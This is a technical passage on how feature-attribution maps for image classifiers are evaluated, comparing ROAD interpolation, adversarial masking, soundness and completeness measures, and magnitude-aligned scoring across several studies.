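Some of the neighbours are usually missing too, so the program solves the equations for all missing pixels together. Rong and colleagues then ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test and measured how well the rankings agreed. In the table, 1 means two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

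| Rankings compared | One fixed colour | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.09 | 0.59 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With interpolation, retraining hardly changes the order of the methods, so ROAD doesn't retrain the model. This reduces the time to evaluate one method from about 100 minutes to 42 seconds.

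Leakage is mainly a problem for retrained networks, because a frozen model has had no chance to learn that a hole on the left means "left". The second row of the table shows nearly the same improvement without retraining, although Rong and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between the two directions to leakage. For a frozen model, the improvement more likely comes from interpolation avoiding the hard edges and flat patches that a fixed colour creates. A frozen model can still react to a familiar shape, like the oval region that looked like a balloon to the classifier in the RISE paper.

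Agreement between the two directions is also an imperfect sign of a good test. In the running example, insertion and deletion favour different rankings even though both use the same eight scores and no information leaks. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

### Replacing features with adversarial values

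Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, object that interpolation can restore some of the evidence it was supposed to remove. Their alternative, Adversarial Information Masking, works in three steps:

1. Change the whole input slightly, in the direction that most increases the model's error, and repeat this ten times. The limit on the total change is just large enough to reduce the model to guessing.
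2. Rank the features with the attribution method under test.
3. Copy the altered values into the top-ranked features and measure the accuracy. Do the same for the bottom-ranked features.

A good ranking should produce a large gap between the two accuracies. Hsieh and colleagues average this gap over different shares of replaced features, up to 50 percent, and divide it by the accuracy lost when every feature is replaced. They compared AIM with zeros and with an extended version of ROAD on nine datasets of images, sounds and recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG).

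The attribution method that came first often depended on the replacement. The nine datasets gave six comparisons, because the sound and EEG data can be divided into features in several ways. In all six, the winner under AIM differed from the winners under zeros and interpolation. Zeros and interpolation gave the same winner in four. For sound spectrograms, the winners under zeros and interpolation were among the worst methods under AIM.

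Hsieh and colleagues give two main reasons to trust AIM more. The first is its consistency. In 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and feature type, AIM gave the closest agreement between the results of removing the most relevant features first and those of removing the least relevant first. On images the result was close, with AIM doing best in five combinations and interpolation in four. They caution that consistency doesn't prove a lack of bias, since a replacement that leaves evidence in place can also be consistent.

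The second reason, that random rankings usually produce gaps closer to 0 under AIM, is weaker evidence than it seems. The top and bottom fifths of a random ranking are both random samples of the features, so the average gap is 0 under any replacement, however biased. Any other result comes from chance, but dividing by the accuracy lost under full replacement can magnify it. If a fully interpolated input still contains usable evidence, that loss is small and a chance gap looks large. AIM avoids this because its full replacement reduces the model to guessing. An edge detector or a central blob would test bias better than a random ranking, because each has a structure that a replacement might favour.

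AIM may also favour maps made from gradients, because it finds its altered values by following the model's gradients. The plain gradient or a smoothed version of it scored best in five of the six comparisons under AIM, but in only two under each of the other replacements. Hsieh and colleagues tested only methods based on gradients or internal activations, so their results don't show how learned masks would score under AIM.

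### Masks that support the wrong answer

Suppose a model still answers "sheep" when it sees only the top-ranked pixels. Gupta and colleagues argue that we can't safely conclude that those pixels explain the answer if another mask makes the same model give a different answer. For example, a model might add contributions of 3, −1 and −1 from three features and answer "yes" when the total is above 0. The full input has a total of 1, so the answer is "yes". Keeping only the first feature also gives "yes", but keeping only the other two gives a total of −2, so the answer is "no".

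Gupta and colleagues found such masks for a network without changing its weights. For one CIFAR-10 picture, the network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. They optimised a mask for "frog", with a penalty on roughness. Its insertion area for "frog" was about 0.71, so the network gave "frog" a fairly high probability over much of the insertion curve. For a picture of a ship, a mask for "cat" reached only 0.18.

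They propose two measures, borrowed from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove false ones. For a map made for a given label,

- completeness = insertion area / probability of the label on the full image;
- soundness = probability of the label on the full image / insertion area.

Both have a maximum of 1, and small minimum values keep very unlikely labels from dominating the result. The method has to produce a map for every label and is scored on its worst one. For example, a network gave one photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". A lightly smoothed mask for "desktop computer" had an insertion area of 0.29 and a soundness of 0.44. A smoother mask had an insertion area of 0.15 and a soundness of 0.89.

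Low soundness doesn't always indicate a bad mask. Covering the desk removes evidence for the competing label, so the network could reasonably become more confident in "desktop computer". A mask that makes the network confident in "frog" when the picture shows a bird is much harder to defend.

The experiments on Imagenette suggest that optimising the curves can make soundness worse. The table compares two versions of Gupta and colleagues' masks that differ only in how strongly the objective penalises roughness.

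| Roughness penalty | Deletion area | Insertion area | Insertion minus deletion | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Strong | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.84 |

Someone who went by the areas alone would choose the weak penalty, even though its masks more easily support wrong labels. Smoothness therefore helps guard against this problem as well as making maps look tidy. This supports the caution of Schinagl and colleagues, who rank regions instead of single pixels and penalise isolated peaks. Ra-NEM ranks single pixels, and its objective does not penalise isolated peaks.

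A method can also pass the soundness test by returning the same map for every label, because that map will rarely give an unlikely label a high score. Gupta and colleagues found that one older method did this, and when they changed their own method to do the same, its soundness rose sharply. Ra-NEM makes only one map per image, for the predicted class, so a good soundness score would mean little. AHA takes a class number as input, so one could generate a map for a wrong class and measure how far that class's probability rises.

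### Explainers that encode the answer

A trained explainer can cause a related problem, which Neil Jethani and colleagues described in 2021. In L2X, the selector and the predictor train together, so they could develop a code. The selector might keep the top left pixel for every cat and the top right pixel for every dog, and the predictor would learn to identify the animal from which pixel was kept. The predictions would be excellent, although neither pixel had anything to do with cats or dogs. A predictor trained separately on random selections wouldn't have learned the code, so its predictions could reveal the problem.

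Ra-NEM and AHA can't develop a shared code with the target model, because its weights are frozen. The system by Formby and colleagues has less protection against this because its mask network and classifier learn together. Even a frozen model, though, may already respond to certain combinations of pixels by accident, as the text models tested by Hase and colleagues seemed to do with words. Explainers could learn such combinations from their many training images, and both Ra-NEM and AHA receive information about the class before they choose the pixels.

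### Training on the test

A method trained to maximise the insertion area should score well on it. This is fair if the user wants the order that retains the most output, since a search for that order should maximise this area. Møller and colleagues argue that if faithfulness as measured by the curves is desirable, optimising the curves is a principled way to get it.

Ra-NEM and one-pass AHA predict rankings for test images whose curves they have never measured, so a good score shows that what they learned carries over to new images. But when these methods beat Integrated Gradients or SHAP, which aim at other quantities, the comparison mainly shows that training succeeded. It doesn't show whether the curves were the right goal, because any flaw in the curves affects both training and evaluation. If a black background happens to make a classifier predict "sheep", training will find rankings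 that benefit from this, and those rankings will score well on the test.

### Order and size

The curves depend only on the order of the features, so they can't test the sizes of the scores. Rescaling a map leaves both areas unchanged. Dropping the minus signs can change them, because a feature with strong evidence against the class moves from the bottom of the ranking towards the top. Hsieh and colleagues therefore treat the signed and unsigned versions of a map as separate methods, and the two often scored differently on sounds and EEG.

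Magnitude-aligned scoring, presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2024, tries to test the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It adds up the scores from the top of the ranking and compares this running total, as a share of the sum of all the scores, with the change in output so far. A larger gap between the two curves gives a worse result.

In the running example, no map that ranks A first can pass this test perfectly. Inserting A raises the output by 0.6, the next feature adds 0.1 whether it is B or C, and the last adds 0.3. A perfect map would need scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in that order, but those scores would rank the last feature above the second. The deletion curve would require different scores, because removing A, B and C in that order lowers the output by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

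Shapley values also do poorly under magnitude-aligned scoring. A's value of 0.367 is 0.23 too low for the first step of insertion and 0.27 too high for the first step of deletion, even though it is exactly A's average contribution across all orderings. Magnitude-aligned scoring tests whether the values predict the changes along one particular path, which is narrower than testing whether they measure importance.

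Other tests of size also favor a particular method by definition. One that Tomsett and colleagues examined replaces single pixels and correlates each drop in output with the pixel's score, so scores from one-at-a-time removal would get a perfect result. The methods they tested all had average correlations close to 0 on CIFAR-10, perhaps because one pixel in 1,024 rarely matters much on its own. Møller and colleagues leave out tests of this kind because these tests rely on a linear relationship between score and output, while Ra-NEM is meant only to rank features.

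### Independent checks

A more convincing test would use something that played no part in training. The table shows how the two trained rankings from 2026 did on four such tests.

| Check | Ra-NEM | AHA |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement not used in training | not tested, since noise, zeros and blur all occur in training | slightly ahead of the best rival with ROAD's interpolation |
| Planted feature that the model is known to use | not tested | found a white circle, but only after refinement on the new model |
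| Target model with scrambled weights | maps changed, as they probably would in any case | no test reported |
| Features of known importance | not tested | not tested |

The planted-circle result is the strongest of these, because the experimenters knew what the classifier had learned to use. But it tests only whether the map finds one decisive feature. A binary mask could do that too, so the result is little evidence that the map ranks the remaining features correctly.

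It is hard to set up a test in which the true importance of each feature is known for a realistic model. Tomsett and colleagues tried to do this with images generated by rules, like those in tests of human visual reasoning. They could work out the true importance maps only for very simple models, and the results didn't predict what happened with larger ones. Hsieh and colleagues leave tests with known relevant features to future work.

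Experimenters can exactly answer the narrower question of which features retain the most output if there are few enough features to test every set. Dividing a photograph into 16 large patches gives 65,536 sets, about eight times as many runs as RISE used for one map on ResNet50. From the retained scores, they could find the best order and the best set of every size, check whether the best sets are nested, and measure how far Ra-NEM or AHA falls short at each size. They could then repeat the calculation with another replacement for the covered patches to see how much the best order depends on the replacement rather than the photograph.
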